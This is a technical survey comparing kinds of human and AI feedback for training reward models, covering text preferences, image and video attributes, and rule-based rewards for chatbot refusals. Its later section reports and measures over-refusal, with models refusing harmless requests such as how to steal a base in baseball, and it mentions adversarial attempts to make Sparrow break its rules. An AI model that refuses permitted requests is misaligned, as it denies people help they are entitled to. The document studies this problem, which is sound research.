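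After publication, RewardBench's maintainer pointed out that 42 of the training prompts overlapped with the benchmark's. Retraining without those prompts lowered the score from 93.7 to 93.3, only 0.3 above helpfulness alone. The paper doesn't report a retrained helpfulness model, so that comparison isn't exact. Using every annotator's verdict and keeping the pairs with wide disagreement lowered the score from 93.7 to 92.3. Cleaning the labels raised the score at least as much as switching from plain preferences to preferences with strength.

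Annotators scored both answers on five attributes before choosing between them. By then they had checked the facts and thought about length and clarity, so their preferences are probably more careful than those of someone who simply reads two answers and picks one. The experiment therefore can't show what a model would have learned from ordinary preferences. It also can't show how much work each kind of label takes, because nobody timed the two tasks separately, and recording a preference takes little effort after ten ratings.

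The model trained twice on the ratings, which covered about 20,000 answers, but only once on the preferences, which covered about 13,500 because some pairs were dropped. Training on preferences took about 53 updates and a third as much computing time, so preferences did remarkably well per training step. They also required only 6,766 labels, compared with about 20,000 for helpfulness and 100,000 for all five attributes.

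RewardBench tests only ranking, which preferences label directly, so it doesn't measure how well a model's scores work for filtering data. A rating model's scores stay close to the 0-to-4 scale, so a developer can filter a training set by keeping only answers that score above 3, which a preference model's relative scores don't allow. Wang and colleagues recommend rating models for filtering data and preference models for RLHF.

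### Forty smaller models

With small base models, the attribute ratings trained clearly better reward models than the preferences did. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues, 2025) trained 40 chat models of 0.5 to 10.3 billion parameters on the HelpSteer2 data, once by regression on the five attributes and once with the plain Bradley-Terry loss on the preferences. Regression scored higher on RewardBench for 37 of the 40 models. Regression averaged about 76 and Bradley-Terry about 63, where chance is 50.

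| Base model | Regression on ratings | Bradley-Terry on preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 88.1 | 72.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.5 | 76.1 |
| Falcon3-10B | 85.9 | 57.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.2 | 68.7 |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 78.9 | 54.5 |
| Phi-3-small | 72.4 | 74.1 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 59.0 | 61.6 |

Ahrabian and colleagues saw much more overfitting and instability with the Bradley-Terry loss than with regression, and concluded that regression depends less on the quality of the base model. Unlike Wang and colleagues, they chose the attribute weights and model checkpoints on validation data, which avoids tuning to the benchmark. But the validation data were preferences, so setting the regression models' attribute weights still took a few hundred preference labels.

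They also suggest that the gap shrinks for stronger base models, which would explain the near tie at 70 billion parameters. Their scores hardly support this. The two strong models they mention, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, have gaps of 10.4 and 15.8 points, compared with an average of 13, and the largest model, Falcon3-10B, has a gap of 28.2.

The poor Bradley-Terry scores are more likely due to a lack of data than to the kind of label. Fewer than 7,000 yes-or-no choices is very little data for a reward model, and the Bradley-Terry loss constrains only the gap between two scores, which leaves a small model many ways to fit the choices. Ratings give a target number for every answer. Ahrabian and colleagues also ignored the strength of the preferences, though using it added only 1.2 points at 70 billion parameters. Ratings seem safer for someone with a small model and a few thousand annotated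 pairs. A later comparison on a harder benchmark showed that the Bradley-Terry loss can work well for models of the same size when there are more pairs to train on.

### What a graded preference should mean

*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) studies why graded preferences might teach a reward model more than binary ones. It points out that Llama 3's developers collected four strengths of preference, treated the top two as the same and discarded the rest, which wasted some of the annotators' work.

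In their framework, a label $Z$ is a number from 0 to 1 that estimates the share of people who would prefer answer A to answer B. "Better" is 1, "the same" is 0.5 and "worse" is 0, and finer scales add values such as 0.75 for "slightly better." The loss is

$$L = -Z\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-Z)\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

where $\Delta$ is A's score minus B's. With $Z = 1$ this is the plain Bradley-Terry loss, which keeps pushing the scores apart forever. With $Z = 0.75$ the loss is smallest at a gap of about 1.1, and with $Z = 0.5$ it is smallest when the scores are equal. A graded label therefore gives the gap a size to aim for. The scaled loss that worked best on HelpSteer2 does something different, because it makes strong preferences count more and sets no target for the gap.

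The theory assumes that labels are right on average. If 80% of people prefer A, then the labels for that pair must average 0.8, whatever scale the annotators use. Under this assumption, finer labels are less noisy. With yes-or-no labels, 80% of annotators give a 1 and 20% give a 0, so the variance is 0.16. If annotators can also declare a tie, 60% might give a 1 and 40% a 0.5. The average is still 0.8, but the variance is 0.06.

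Liu and colleagues prove that graded labels reduce Rademacher complexity, which measures how easily a family of models can fit random noise. Lower complexity gives a better guarantee on new data. In their experiments, finer labels produced more accurate reward models on both familiar and unfamiliar data, and including a certain share of ties also helped. Wang and colleagues instead discarded about 2,000 HelpSteer2 pairs whose average preference was near zero. Those pairs might have helped the model learn which answers deserve nearly equal scores.

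The assumption that "slightly better" means 75% of people share the preference is the weak point. HelpSteer2's guidelines use the phrase for a small difference in quality, and almost everyone might agree that one answer is slightly better. To fix this, Liu and colleagues propose telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would agree. It's unclear whether people can estimate such shares reliably, and even a fixed scale can mean different things to different groups of annotators, as NVIDIA's next data set suggests.

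### What HelpSteer3 kept

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the HelpSteer3 data set of 40,476 pairs. Annotators recorded which response they preferred and how strongly, and explained the choice in one or two sentences, but did not rate the five attributes. The data set covers general questions, science, programming and 13 languages besides English. Annotators for the specialised parts needed a relevant degree, work experience or fluency.

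One company supplied the annotators for the general, science and programming questions, and most of their verdicts were near "better." Another company's annotators labelled the other languages, and their verdicts clustered around zero. The researchers suggest that the companies may have trained people to use the scale differently, though the questions in other languages may also have been easier, so that the answers differed less in quality. If the companies caused the difference, the same strength label means different things in different parts of the data, and the labels can't all be right on average in the way Liu and colleagues' theory requires.

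Wang and colleagues replaced RewardBench with RM-Bench because the best models had passed 95% on RewardBench and some of its pairs contain accidental clues, such as a typical layout for correct answers in mathematics. Each losing answer in RM-Bench is a good answer with errors inserted, and in the hard pairs it is also longer or more heavily formatted. The model that scored 94.1 on RewardBench got 70.7% on RM-Bench overall and 48.0% on the hard pairs, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. An 8-billion-parameter model from another team, trained with the Bradley-Terry approach on a mixture of data sets, got 70.1% overall.

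A verbosity rating could help prevent that kind of failure, since it measures how long an answer is for its purpose separately from how good it is. But this advantage is only a possibility, because the comparison did not include a run of the five-attribute model on RM-Bench, and RewardBench could not have revealed it.

The same problem appears in the programming part of HelpSteer3, where annotators judged whether code had enough comments and followed good style, as well as whether it worked. A reward model trained only on those preferences scored 54.8% on the coding questions in JudgeBench, where only correctness counts. Its training labels did not distinguish preferences based on style from those based on working code.

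More and better preferences raised accuracy. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct scored 77.3% on RM-Bench when trained on the HelpSteer2 preferences, 79.9% when trained on HelpSteer3's English questions, and 82.4% when trained on its questions in other languages. All three runs used the scaled loss.

They also trained reward models that write a critique before giving a score, using reinforcement learning, which doesn't require the model to copy an annotator's explanation. This approach scored 81.7% on the HelpSteer2 preferences, compared with 77.3%, but part of the improvement may come from its different base model, which had already learned to reason before answering. It also needs more than 100 times as much compute per judgment, which makes it impractical for most RLHF.

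The most accurate ordinary reward model did not produce the best policy. The reward model trained on the other languages scored 82.4% on RM-Bench, but training against it raised the Llama policy's Arena-Hard score only from 62.4 to 69.8. Training against the English reward model raised it to 87.0, and training against the old HelpSteer2 model, which scored 70.7% on RM-Bench, raised it to 80.7. The English reward model favored long answers much more strongly, and the language model that judges Arena-Hard may also favor them.

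## Image ratings where fine-grained feedback did no better

On HelpSteer2, the four criterion ratings added almost nothing to a large reward model's accuracy. In *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down* (Collins, Kim and colleagues, 2024), which studied generated images, reward models trained on up to twelve attributes predicted people's overall ratings less accurately than a model trained on the overall ratings alone. The attribute-trained models did better in a second experiment, in which the researchers had decided in advance which attributes made an image good. AI models supplied the attribute labels in both experiments, so neither directly tests attribute labels from people.

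Fine-grained labels seem well suited to images, since a picture can look good without following the prompt, or the reverse.

### Attributes first, then a weighted sum

Collins and colleagues built their fine-grained reward model as a concept bottleneck model, which predicts attributes that people can understand and then computes its answer from those predictions alone. It has two stages:

$$\hat{s}_k = \sigma\big(f_k(x)\big), \qquad R(x) = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_{k=1}^{M} w_k\,\hat{s}_k\Big)$$

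Here $x$ is an image with its prompt, and $\hat{s}_k$ is the predicted probability that the image has attribute $k$. The first stage, $f$, is a small neural network trained on attribute labels, with one output for each of the $M$ attributes. The second stage learns the weights $w_k$ and the constant $b$ from overall ratings, with the first stage frozen.

Suppose the weights are 2 for "photorealistic" and −1 for "chaotic", and $b$ is 0. An image with predictions of 0.9 and 0.2 gets a sum of 1.6 and a reward of 0.83. An image with predictions of 0.5 and 0.1 gets a sum of 0.9 and a reward of 0.71. A developer can see that the first image scored higher because it was rated more realistic, and can lower the weight on realism for a client who wants cartoons.

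The drawback of this transparency is that the second stage receives only the predictions, not the image. Two images with the same predictions get the same reward, even if one has a much better composition.

The comparison model used the same kind of network with a single output. It learned directly from the overall ratings and could use anything in its input that helped. The inputs to both models were embeddings, which are lists of numbers that existing models compute from the image and the prompt. These stayed fixed during training. The second stage of the two-stage model also learned from the overall ratings, so for any given set of images, the two-stage model was trained on all the labels the comparison model had, plus the attribute labels.

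### Human ratings and simulated attributes

The first experiment used about 5,000 images that DALL-E and Stable Diffusion generated from more than 1,300 prompts. Nine people rated each image from 1 to 4 on how well it would serve a particular purpose (phone background, T-shirt or presentation slide). The researchers averaged the ratings and converted each average to "good" or "bad". They used half of the prompts for training, a quarter for validation and a quarter for testing.

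For eight of the attributes, they asked PaLI, a Google model that reads images and text, whether the image was distorted, photorealistic, bright, captivating, chaotic, visually compelling, disturbing or funny. The other four attributes covered how well the image matched the prompt's objects, adjectives, actions and spatial relations. For these, an automatic system generated questions from the prompt, such as what colour the backpack is, and a second model checked the answers against the image.

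The researchers measured accuracy by ROC-AUC, the probability that a reward model scores a random good image above a random bad one. Given the same number of images, the model trained on overall ratings was more accurate. The two-stage model did better with both groups of attributes than with the eight image-quality attributes alone, but it never matched the model trained on overall ratings.

The comparison at equal cost had a similar result. This is unsurprising, because the researchers counted each attribute label as costing the same as an overall rating, so the two-stage model got far fewer images for the same budget.

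### What people chose

Reward models are meant to improve image generators, but retraining a generator for every reward model is impractical. Collins and colleagues instead used rejection sampling, generating many images and keeping those that the reward model scored highest. They selected 194 pairs on which the two reward models disagreed strongly, with one image scored highly by the overall model and the other by the twelve-attribute model. Three people compared each pair.

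Of 582 votes, 149 (25.6%) went to the overall model's image and 145 (24.9%) to the twelve-attribute model's. Raters were unsure in the other 49.5%. The researchers had picked pairs on which the two models disagreed, so a real difference should have been fairly easy to see. The overall model was better at predicting ratings, but it did not choose better pictures.

One reason may be that the new images came from a different generator than the ones in the training data. The overall model's lead on familiar images may have come partly from patterns that don't hold elsewhere. The test could also easily have missed a small advantage for either model, because it had only 194 pairs and a high share of "unsure" answers.

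### Seconds per question

The researchers also ran the eight image-quality questions as separate tasks on the same pairs and recorded the average time per answer. The questions included which image was more distorted and which was brighter.

| Question | Seconds per answer | Answers of "unsure" |
|---|---|---|
| Which image do you prefer? | 52.7 | 49.5% |
| More distorted | 56.1 | 31.3% |
| More chaotic | 24.1 | 73.9% |
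| More captivating | 20.2 | 62.5% |
| More photorealistic | 19.4 | 37.5% |
| More disturbing | 19.2 | 83.2% |
| More bright | 18.4 | 43.6% |
| More visually compelling | 16.2 | 63.6% |
| Funnier | 12.8 | 98.6% |

The eight attribute questions took 186 seconds in total, about 3.5 times as long as the overall question. In the long-answer experiment, marking errors and comparing answers took equal time. Answering all eight questions in one sitting would probably take less than the total, because the rater would only have to study the images once.

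The average attribute question took 23 seconds, less than half as long as the overall one, so the equal-cost comparison overstated the effort of collecting attribute labels. Correcting this would not change the result, because the two-stage model also did worse at equal numbers of images, where its extra labels were not counted against it.

How quickly raters answer a question is a poor guide to whether the attribute is worth rating. Raters answered the humour question fastest, but only 1.4% of their answers picked an image, so each definite answer took about 15 minutes of rating, compared with 31 seconds for photorealism. Raters took longest on distortion, but it was also the question they could most often decide. These rates depend on the images, and a set of cartoons might produce many definite answers about humour.

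### Three attributes that decide the verdict

The attributes that mattered to the nine raters were unknown, so Collins and colleagues designed a second experiment in which the attributes behind each label were known. They replaced the human ratings with "good" or "bad" labels from a decision tree, a rule that checked in turn whether PaLI had marked the image as photorealistic, visually compelling and chaotic. The images were the same, but the reward models no longer saw the prompts.

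The two-stage model trained on those three attributes beat the model trained only on the rule's verdicts, as expected when the attribute labels cover everything the verdict depends on.

Adding the remaining image-quality attributes to the three made little difference. Training only on attributes that the rule ignored made the model much worse. The model's second stage put weight on related qualities, such as "captivating" in place of "visually compelling", but these were poor substitutes. A developer who picks the wrong attributes therefore pays for the labels and gets a less accurate model.

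Even the model with the right attributes did not score perfectly, although the rule was exact. The researchers suspect that the embeddings leave out some information the model needs.

Rating the three attributes in the rule would take a person about 60 seconds according to the timing table, close to the 53 seconds for one overall judgment. But the two-stage model also needs the overall label, so each image would take roughly twice as long to rate. The experiment compared models at equal numbers of images, so it doesn't show whether three attributes on one image are more useful for training than overall labels on two.

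### Why the attributes lost

Collins and colleagues offer several explanations for the first result, and the second experiment tests only one of them, the choice of attributes. It shows that the wrong attributes can seriously hurt performance. It can't show that they caused the first result, but two other findings suggest they did. A two-stage model that had both groups of attributes put most of its weight on how well the image matched the prompt, so the eight image-quality attributes probably had little to do with what satisfied people. Raters could also rarely say which of two images was funnier or more disturbing.

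PaLI's answers may also differ from the ones people would give. The second experiment avoids this problem because the researchers built the rule from PaLI's own answers, so the labels are correct by definition. Simulated labels are also a weak test of richer feedback in general, since they add only a model's reading of the image and nothing a person noticed. Today's graders may be considerably better than PaLI. *RubricRL* (2025) trains an image generator on AI-written criteria, with GPT-o4-mini as the grader. The grader matched human judgments in 94.8% of cases, and people picked that generator's images more often than those from generators trained with other rewards.

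The two-stage model may also be too simple. A weighted sum gives photorealism the same importance in every picture, but the researchers give the example of a user who wants realistic owls for a presentation and less realistic ones for a T-shirt. The overall ratings averaged over such different uses. The second experiment shows that the model can work in the easy case where the target is a short rule over known attributes. Human taste probably doesn't follow such a rule, and the other network could combine features in more complicated ways.

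In *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (2025), Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues applied a more flexible two-stage design to text, with weights that depend on the prompt. GPT-4o labelled which of two answers was better on each of ten attributes, and an algorithm chose which of these labels to request. Requesting the most informative labels helped the model learn the attributes that explain its scores faster than requesting labels at random, but it predicted overall preferences about equally well either way.

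### Later models with human attribute labels

Image and video researchers have since collected attribute labels from people on a large scale. *VisionReward* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) most closely matches the design that failed. Trained annotators answered 61 yes-or-no questions about images and 64 about videos, giving about 5 million answers on 81,000 items. Two annotators gave the same answer about 89% of the time. The researchers trained a vision-language model to answer the questions, then learned a weight for each answer from people's preferences between pairs of items.

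On HPDv2, a standard test of image preferences, VisionReward agreed with people on 81.7% of pairs, while HPSv2, which learned from overall preferences, agreed on 83.3%. On a second image test, VisionReward scored 59.5% and the best rival scored 57.6%. So for images, VisionReward, trained on millions of human answers, did about as well as models that had learned from overall choices.

VisionReward's clear win came on six-second videos, where it reached 72.1% and the best rival reached 62.5%. Most of the rivals were built for single images and couldn't judge motion. The test videos also came from the same three generators as most of VisionReward's training videos, which the other models may not have been trained on. The fine-grained labels may have helped, but this comparison can't separate their effect from those advantages.

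VisionReward's accuracy rose as the researchers added questions, whereas extra attributes had added little in the decision-tree experiment. The difference makes sense, because three attributes fully determined the decision-tree rule, while real preferences depend on many qualities that nobody can list with confidence. Asking dozens of questions reduces the risk of missing the ones that matter, but it requires a lot of annotation.

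The second stage, however, needed very few preferences. With 200 pairs for learning the weights, the model reached 77.6% on HPDv2, and accuracy levelled off at 81.3% with 4,000. This efficiency depends on already having the other 5 million labels.

*MJ-VIDEO* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes a fairer comparison, because both of its models start from the same 2-billion-parameter video model. Annotators scored 5,421 pairs of videos on 28 criteria, grouped into five aspects such as safety and coherence, then chose the better video on each aspect and overall. The full reward model learned from all of these labels. A simpler version that predicted an overall score directly from the video did worse by an average of 5.45% across three test sets.

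That result favours the criteria, but part of the gain may come from the full model's structure, which includes a component that adjusts the weights to each video. Tong and colleagues say little about how they trained the simpler version. Each pair also had 72 labels, where a plain preference needs one, and the paper doesn't test whether spending the same annotation time on overall preferences for more videos would have closed the gap.

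Whether annotators score or compare can matter as well as how detailed their labels are. Collins and colleagues trained only on scores for single images. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, had the same annotators score videos from 1 to 5 and compare them in pairs, each time judging visual quality, motion and match with the prompt separately. Reward models trained on the comparisons were more accurate at every training set size. Annotators could still tell which of two videos was better after giving both the same score, much as they could on HelpSteer2. A two-stage model that learned its attributes from comparisons might have done better than the one that lost, but nobody has tested this on the same images.

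Separate criteria have a more practical use when a generator trains against the reward for a long time. The *LongCat-Video Technical Report* (2025) found that training with HPSv3, a general preference reward, on its own pushed the model towards videos with little movement. Adding separate rewards for motion and prompt match, from models tuned on annotated data, counteracted this. The researchers kept HPSv3 because it still improved visual quality.

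## Rule-based rewards against human feedback for refusals

Refusals are a natural place to try criterion labels because a developer can write down how a chatbot should turn down a dangerous request, whereas it is hard to list everything that makes a picture appealing. A chatbot can fail by explaining how to build a bomb, or by over-refusing, which means rejecting a harmless question that only sounds dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process.

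In 2022, DeepMind researchers asked people whether a chatbot had broken specific rules. Two years later, OpenAI researchers used a language model for most of the judging and reported a better balance of safety and usefulness than human ratings produced.

### Sparrow and its 23 rules

DeepMind's chatbot, Sparrow, answers factual questions and can search Google for evidence. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, trained it on two kinds of human label. For usefulness, raters saw several replies to the same message and picked the one they liked most. For harm, the researchers wrote 23 rules, including bans on threats, hateful comments and pretending to be human. Participants tried to trick Sparrow into breaking the rules, and raters judged whether it had, which produced 14,576 dialogues.

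A single reward model covers all the rules. It takes a dialogue and the text of one rule and predicts "Yes" or "No" for whether Sparrow broke that rule. Sparrow was then trained against this model and a second one trained on the preferences.

After Sparrow was trained, participants who tried to trick it into breaking its rules succeeded 8% of the time. According to DeepMind's *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022), the original dialogue model broke the rules roughly three times as often. Sparrow did not improve on some rules. The original model was not trained on rule labels or preference labels, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of using separate rules.

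Glaese and colleagues report that asking raters about each rule separately let them collect more targeted judgments and allowed for more efficient reward models.

A rater who checks several rules makes several judgments about one dialogue, so any gain measured per dialogue would be smaller if measured per judgment. A more efficient reward model also does not necessarily lead to a better policy.

### Turning guidelines into yes/no questions

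Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, kept the specific rules but used a language model as the judge. They began with written guidelines covering erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. Within each area, the guidelines separate requests that a chatbot should refuse from similar ones it should answer, such as a request to classify a hateful text. Each request then calls for one of three kinds of reply:

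- a hard refusal, which is a short apology and a statement that the chatbot can't help;
- a soft refusal, for someone who talks about harming themselves, which acknowledges their feelings and encourages them to seek help but gives no methods;
- a full answer.

The researchers broke these descriptions into 21 propositions, which are yes/no statements about a reply, such as "contains a short apology," "criticizes the user's request" and "contains disallowed content." They had noticed that language models are more accurate at answering one narrow question than at rating a reply against long guidelines. The same propositions apply to every request of a given kind, whereas some other methods use a rubric written for each prompt.

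A grader reads the conversation and one proposition, with instructions to answer only yes or no. The method uses the probability the grader assigns to "yes," so a doubtful case counts for less than a clear one. *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar approach that compares the probabilities of "Safe" and "Unsafe" on ten types of harm.

Mu and colleagues also grouped the propositions into five classes, from "ideal" to "disallowed." A hard refusal is ideal if it apologizes, declines and has none of the undesired qualities. They calculated the probability of each class from the grader's probabilities for the individual propositions. The propositions and classes give 20 numbers for a hard refusal, 23 for a soft refusal and 18 for an answer.

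### Fitting the weights

The total reward for a reply $c$ to a prompt $p$ is

$$R_{\text{tot}}(p,c) = R_{\text{rm}}(p,c) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\phi_i(p,c)$$

where $R_{\text{rm}}$ is the score from a reward model trained on human preferences about helpfulness, $\phi_i$ is one of the grader's probabilities and $w_i$ is its weight. The sum on the right is the rule-based reward.

The weights come from ranked examples. For each of about 6,700 prompts, the researchers had a model write four replies of known quality. For a request that calls for a hard refusal, these were one perfect refusal, two refusals with random flaws and one reply with the disallowed content. The guidelines determine the order, so nobody has to compare the replies. For every pair in which $c_a$ should rank above $c_b$, the loss is

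$$L = \max\big(0,\; 1 - [R_{\text{tot}}(p,c_a) - R_{\text{tot}}(p,c_b)]\big)$$

This is a hinge loss, which is zero once the better reply scores at least 1 higher than the worse one, whereas the Bradley-Terry loss keeps pushing the scores apart.

Suppose a user asks how to build a bomb, and the rule-based reward has only three propositions, with weights of 1 for refusing, −2 for scolding the user and −4 for disallowed content. The numbers here are invented.

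| Reply | Refuses | Scolds | Disallowed | Rule-based reward | Helpfulness score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short apology and refusal | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.2 | 1.10 |
| Refusal with a lecture | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.01 | −0.89 | 0.5 | −0.39 |
| Instructions for a bomb | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 | −3.85 | 1.5 | −2.35 |

The helpfulness score alone ranks the instructions first, but the total puts the replies in the right order. If the weight on scolding were only −1, the short refusal would score 0.61 higher than the lecture. The order would still be right, but the loss would be 0.39, so the fitting would keep increasing the penalty.

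The weights are so few that fitting them takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per category are enough. The result depends on the helpfulness model, because the weights only have to correct that model's errors. In Mu and colleagues' tests, the helpfulness model alone did not separate perfect refusals from bad refusals or disallowed content, but the combined reward did.

### Safety against over-refusal

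The researchers trained three policies of a size comparable to GPT-4. One learned only from helpfulness data, the second also learned from human safety ratings, and the third also learned from the rule-based reward. The human annotators had spent several months on similar work. They scored four replies to each prompt from 1 to 7 under detailed guidelines, with 7 for a perfect refusal and 1 for disallowed content.

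Members of the research team then judged replies from all three policies without knowing which policy had produced each one. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the other two columns, so it lies closer to the lower one.

| Policy | Replies without disallowed content | Safe requests answered | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
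| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The human-feedback policy refused 15.3% of safe requests, while the rule-based policy refused 3.0%. In one of the paper's examples, the human-feedback policy refused to discuss strategy for stealing a base in baseball. All three policies scored similarly on general knowledge and reasoning tests.

The first column makes the policies look more alike on safety than they are. It seems to cover all 353 prompts in this test, because the reported standard errors are too small for a score based on only 70 of them. The other 283 were safe requests, and many were unlikely to lead to disallowed content. If every unsafe reply came from the 70 prompts that were not safe requests, the rule-based policy failed on about 14% of them and the helpfulness-only policy on about a third.

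A larger test supports this reading. On 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, the grader found disallowed content in 30.7% of the helpfulness-only policy's replies, 4.0% of the rule-based policy's and 0.2% of the human-feedback policy's. Human feedback produced the safest policy, but the combined score ranks it below the helpfulness-only policy because the score counts a needless refusal as equal to a harmful answer. A developer who thinks harmful answers are much worse than needless refusals might well choose the human-feedback policy.

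The size of the over-refusal problem also depends on the test. On 198 safe prompts from XSTest, a public set of harmless questions that contain alarming words, the human-feedback policy refused 4.5% and the rule-based policy refused 0.5%, a difference of eight prompts.

Human feedback also did better on the style of hard refusals, which the rules describe in detail. In a smaller version of the experiment, 93.8% of the human-feedback policy's replies to requests that called for a hard refusal were in the ideal style, compared with 76.7% for the rule-based policy. Style was measured with the same propositions used to train the rule-based policy, so any bias should have favoured that policy. A policy that refuses very readily may also be more likely to refuse in the ideal style.

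### Which parts of the method mattered

Mu and colleagues ran their ablations on that smaller policy, which used about 0.5% of the larger one's training compute. In each ablation, they removed or changed one part of the method. The combined scores below come from the grader and have standard errors of 0.8 to 1.5 points.

| Training | Combined score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 89.9 |
| Human safety ratings | 85.7 |
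| Human safety ratings on only 518 replies | 81.5 |
| Synthetic ideal replies, no rule-based reward | 92.3 |
| Rule-based reward, no synthetic ideal replies | 92.2 |
| Rule-based reward with hand-set weights | 93.1 |
| Full rule-based method | 94.1 |
| Full method on top of the human-feedback reward model | 93.9 |

Before reinforcement learning, the full method trains the policy to imitate the ideal replies from the synthetic data. That step alone produced 2.4 of the 4.2 points that the full method gained over helpfulness data. Good examples can therefore produce more than half of the improvement on this measure without any criterion scores during reinforcement learning.

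The hand-set weights were equally spaced from 1 for the ideal class to −1 for disallowed content. They did almost as well on the combined score, but only 2.9% of hard refusals were in the ideal style. Multiplying the weights by ten raised this to 67.5%. Training also rewards the policy for helpfulness, so a rule with the right sign but a small weight can have little effect.

The rule-based reward could also correct a reward model that was too cautious. Adding it to the human-feedback reward model cut over-refusals by 16 percentage points. Adding it to a reward model trained on outdated safety data cut them by 10 points and also improved safety. OpenAI says in *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* that it has used the method since the launch of GPT-4, partly because changes in safety policy can make existing human feedback obsolete.

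The mix of training prompts affected the policy's behavior, as did the labels and weights. Training on more requests that call for a hard refusal made the policy safer but more likely to over-refuse, and training on fewer had the opposite effect. Soft refusals had poor style until the researchers raised the number of self-harm prompts from about a quarter of the number of safe prompts to about the same number.

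### The saving in human labels

The rule-based method needed human labels for 518 replies to tune the grader's instructions. The human-feedback baseline needed ratings of four replies to each of about 6,700 prompts, or roughly 27,000 ratings. These ratings still made up only about 1% of the baseline reward model's data, most of which concerned helpfulness.

Counting replies overstates the reduction in labeling, because the researchers labeled each reply for every relevant proposition. With 13 to 18 propositions per kind of reply, that comes to about 7,600 yes/no labels, a little over a quarter of the number of human ratings. The researchers also had to write the propositions, check the grader's mistakes and revise its instructions, often several times for a single proposition. Besides rating replies, the annotators had to produce varied replies and write an ideal one for every prompt.

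When the researchers cut the human ratings to 518 replies, the combined score fell to 81.5. They describe this as only a rough comparison, because different people labelled the two sets. They also suspect that a reward model can't learn the boundary between safe and unsafe requests from so few ratings.

The saving depended on a strong grader. Mu and colleagues tested graders of four sizes on the 518 hand-labelled replies. They also measured how often each grader's reward ranked a worse reply above the ideal one on prompts the model should answer.

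| Grader | Training compute, relative to the largest | Accuracy on propositions | Ranking errors on safe requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra small | 0.001% | 43.8% | 32.7% |
| Small | 0.1% | 68.1% | 17.3% |
| Medium | 0.5% | 74.8% | 5.4% |
| Large | 100% | 93.6% | 1.5% |

The smallest grader's average accuracy was worse than chance. It was right only 5.6% of the time about whether a reply contained a refusal, so its errors were systematic. On the same proposition, the small grader scored 94.4%, but the larger medium grader scored only 29.1%. Even the largest grader was only 82.9% accurate on the most demanding proposition, whether a reply gave a complete and accurate answer.

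Weaker graders produced policies that were about as safe but refused more safe requests. The researchers suggest that a weak grader mostly rewards refusal, so the policy learns to refuse well but too often. Refusal style was good with the smallest graders, worse with intermediate ones and good again with the largest. A developer without a strong grader would need fewer human labels but get more of the over-refusal that the method was meant to fix.

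### What the comparison can isolate

Vague instructions can spoil human labels, however detailed the labels are. In one OpenAI experiment, some annotators ranking replies about self-harm preferred those with a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help people in other countries. If annotators have no instruction on a point, they have to use their own judgment, and a reward model trained on these rankings would learn to favor replies with the US number. Fixing this often means relabelling or collecting new data.

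The rules for soft refusals handle this case by favoring replies that encourage the user to seek professional help without naming specific resources. A line in the annotators' guidelines could also have prevented the problem, and a rule writer who never thought about users abroad could have made the same mistake. Still, rules are easier to correct because the developer can change a proposition or its role, refit the weights and train again without discarding old labels.

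The two methods also differ in when the judgments enter training. Mu and colleagues' first human-feedback policy refused every safe prompt in their evaluation. Annotators were told to collect varied replies, but not how often to include a refusal of a safe request. Only a third of the safe prompts had one, so the data contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones. The resulting reward model scored needless refusals almost as high as helpful answers. The researchers fixed the data by adding bad refusals from a list of about 50, and their reported baseline uses the fixed data.

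Each of those ratings could have been correct, but the reward model was trained on too few examples of a refusal losing. The rule-based reward avoids this problem because the grader scores whatever the policy writes during training, including needless refusals that no annotator saw. But a grader that gave each reply one overall mark from 1 to 7 would have the same advantage. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) describes a similar setup for harmless prompts, where the reward averages a general helpfulness score with a language model's 1-to-5 rating of how strongly the reply refuses.

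The annotators also worked from criteria, since their guidelines told them which flaws should lower a score, but they recorded one number where the grader recorded about 20. Measuring the effect of that detail would require two more policies, one trained on propositions that people had marked and one on overall scores from the grader, and Mu and colleagues trained neither. The two arms also used different ideal replies for imitation and different labels for which requests were safe. The rule-based method's automatic labels matched the human ones for 85% of the requests that the policy should answer.

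In addition, the judges in the human test were researchers who knew the guidelines extremely well, so their verdicts show how well each policy followed those guidelines, but not which policy ordinary users would prefer or whether users would agree with the guidelines about what to refuse.

### Checking the grader's decisions

Lyu and Rahmani (2026), in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, object that rule-based rewards still leave a prompted language model to decide whether a rule is met, a decision that is difficult to verify. In their method, a language model records facts about the request and each reply, such as the topic, whether the user wants step-by-step instructions, and whether the reply refuses. Eight fixed rules turn these records into verdicts. For example, a refusal counts as justified if the topic is sensitive and the user asked for a method.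 The verdicts on two replies determine which is preferred.

Anyone can recompute a preference from the stored records without rerunning the model and see which recorded fact led to it, but those facts may be wrong. The model's output was unusable for eight of 200 test prompts, all of them harmful requests about self-harm, where a mistake could be especially serious.

Lyu and Rahmani trained a policy on 465 of these preferences. It refused 85.0% of 655 toxic prompts, but also 40.8% of 1,319 harmless prompts chosen because they resembled unsafe ones. Their method turns the criteria into preferences before training, a step Mu and colleagues avoided because it can lose details.

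## Checklists written for each prompt against one overall score

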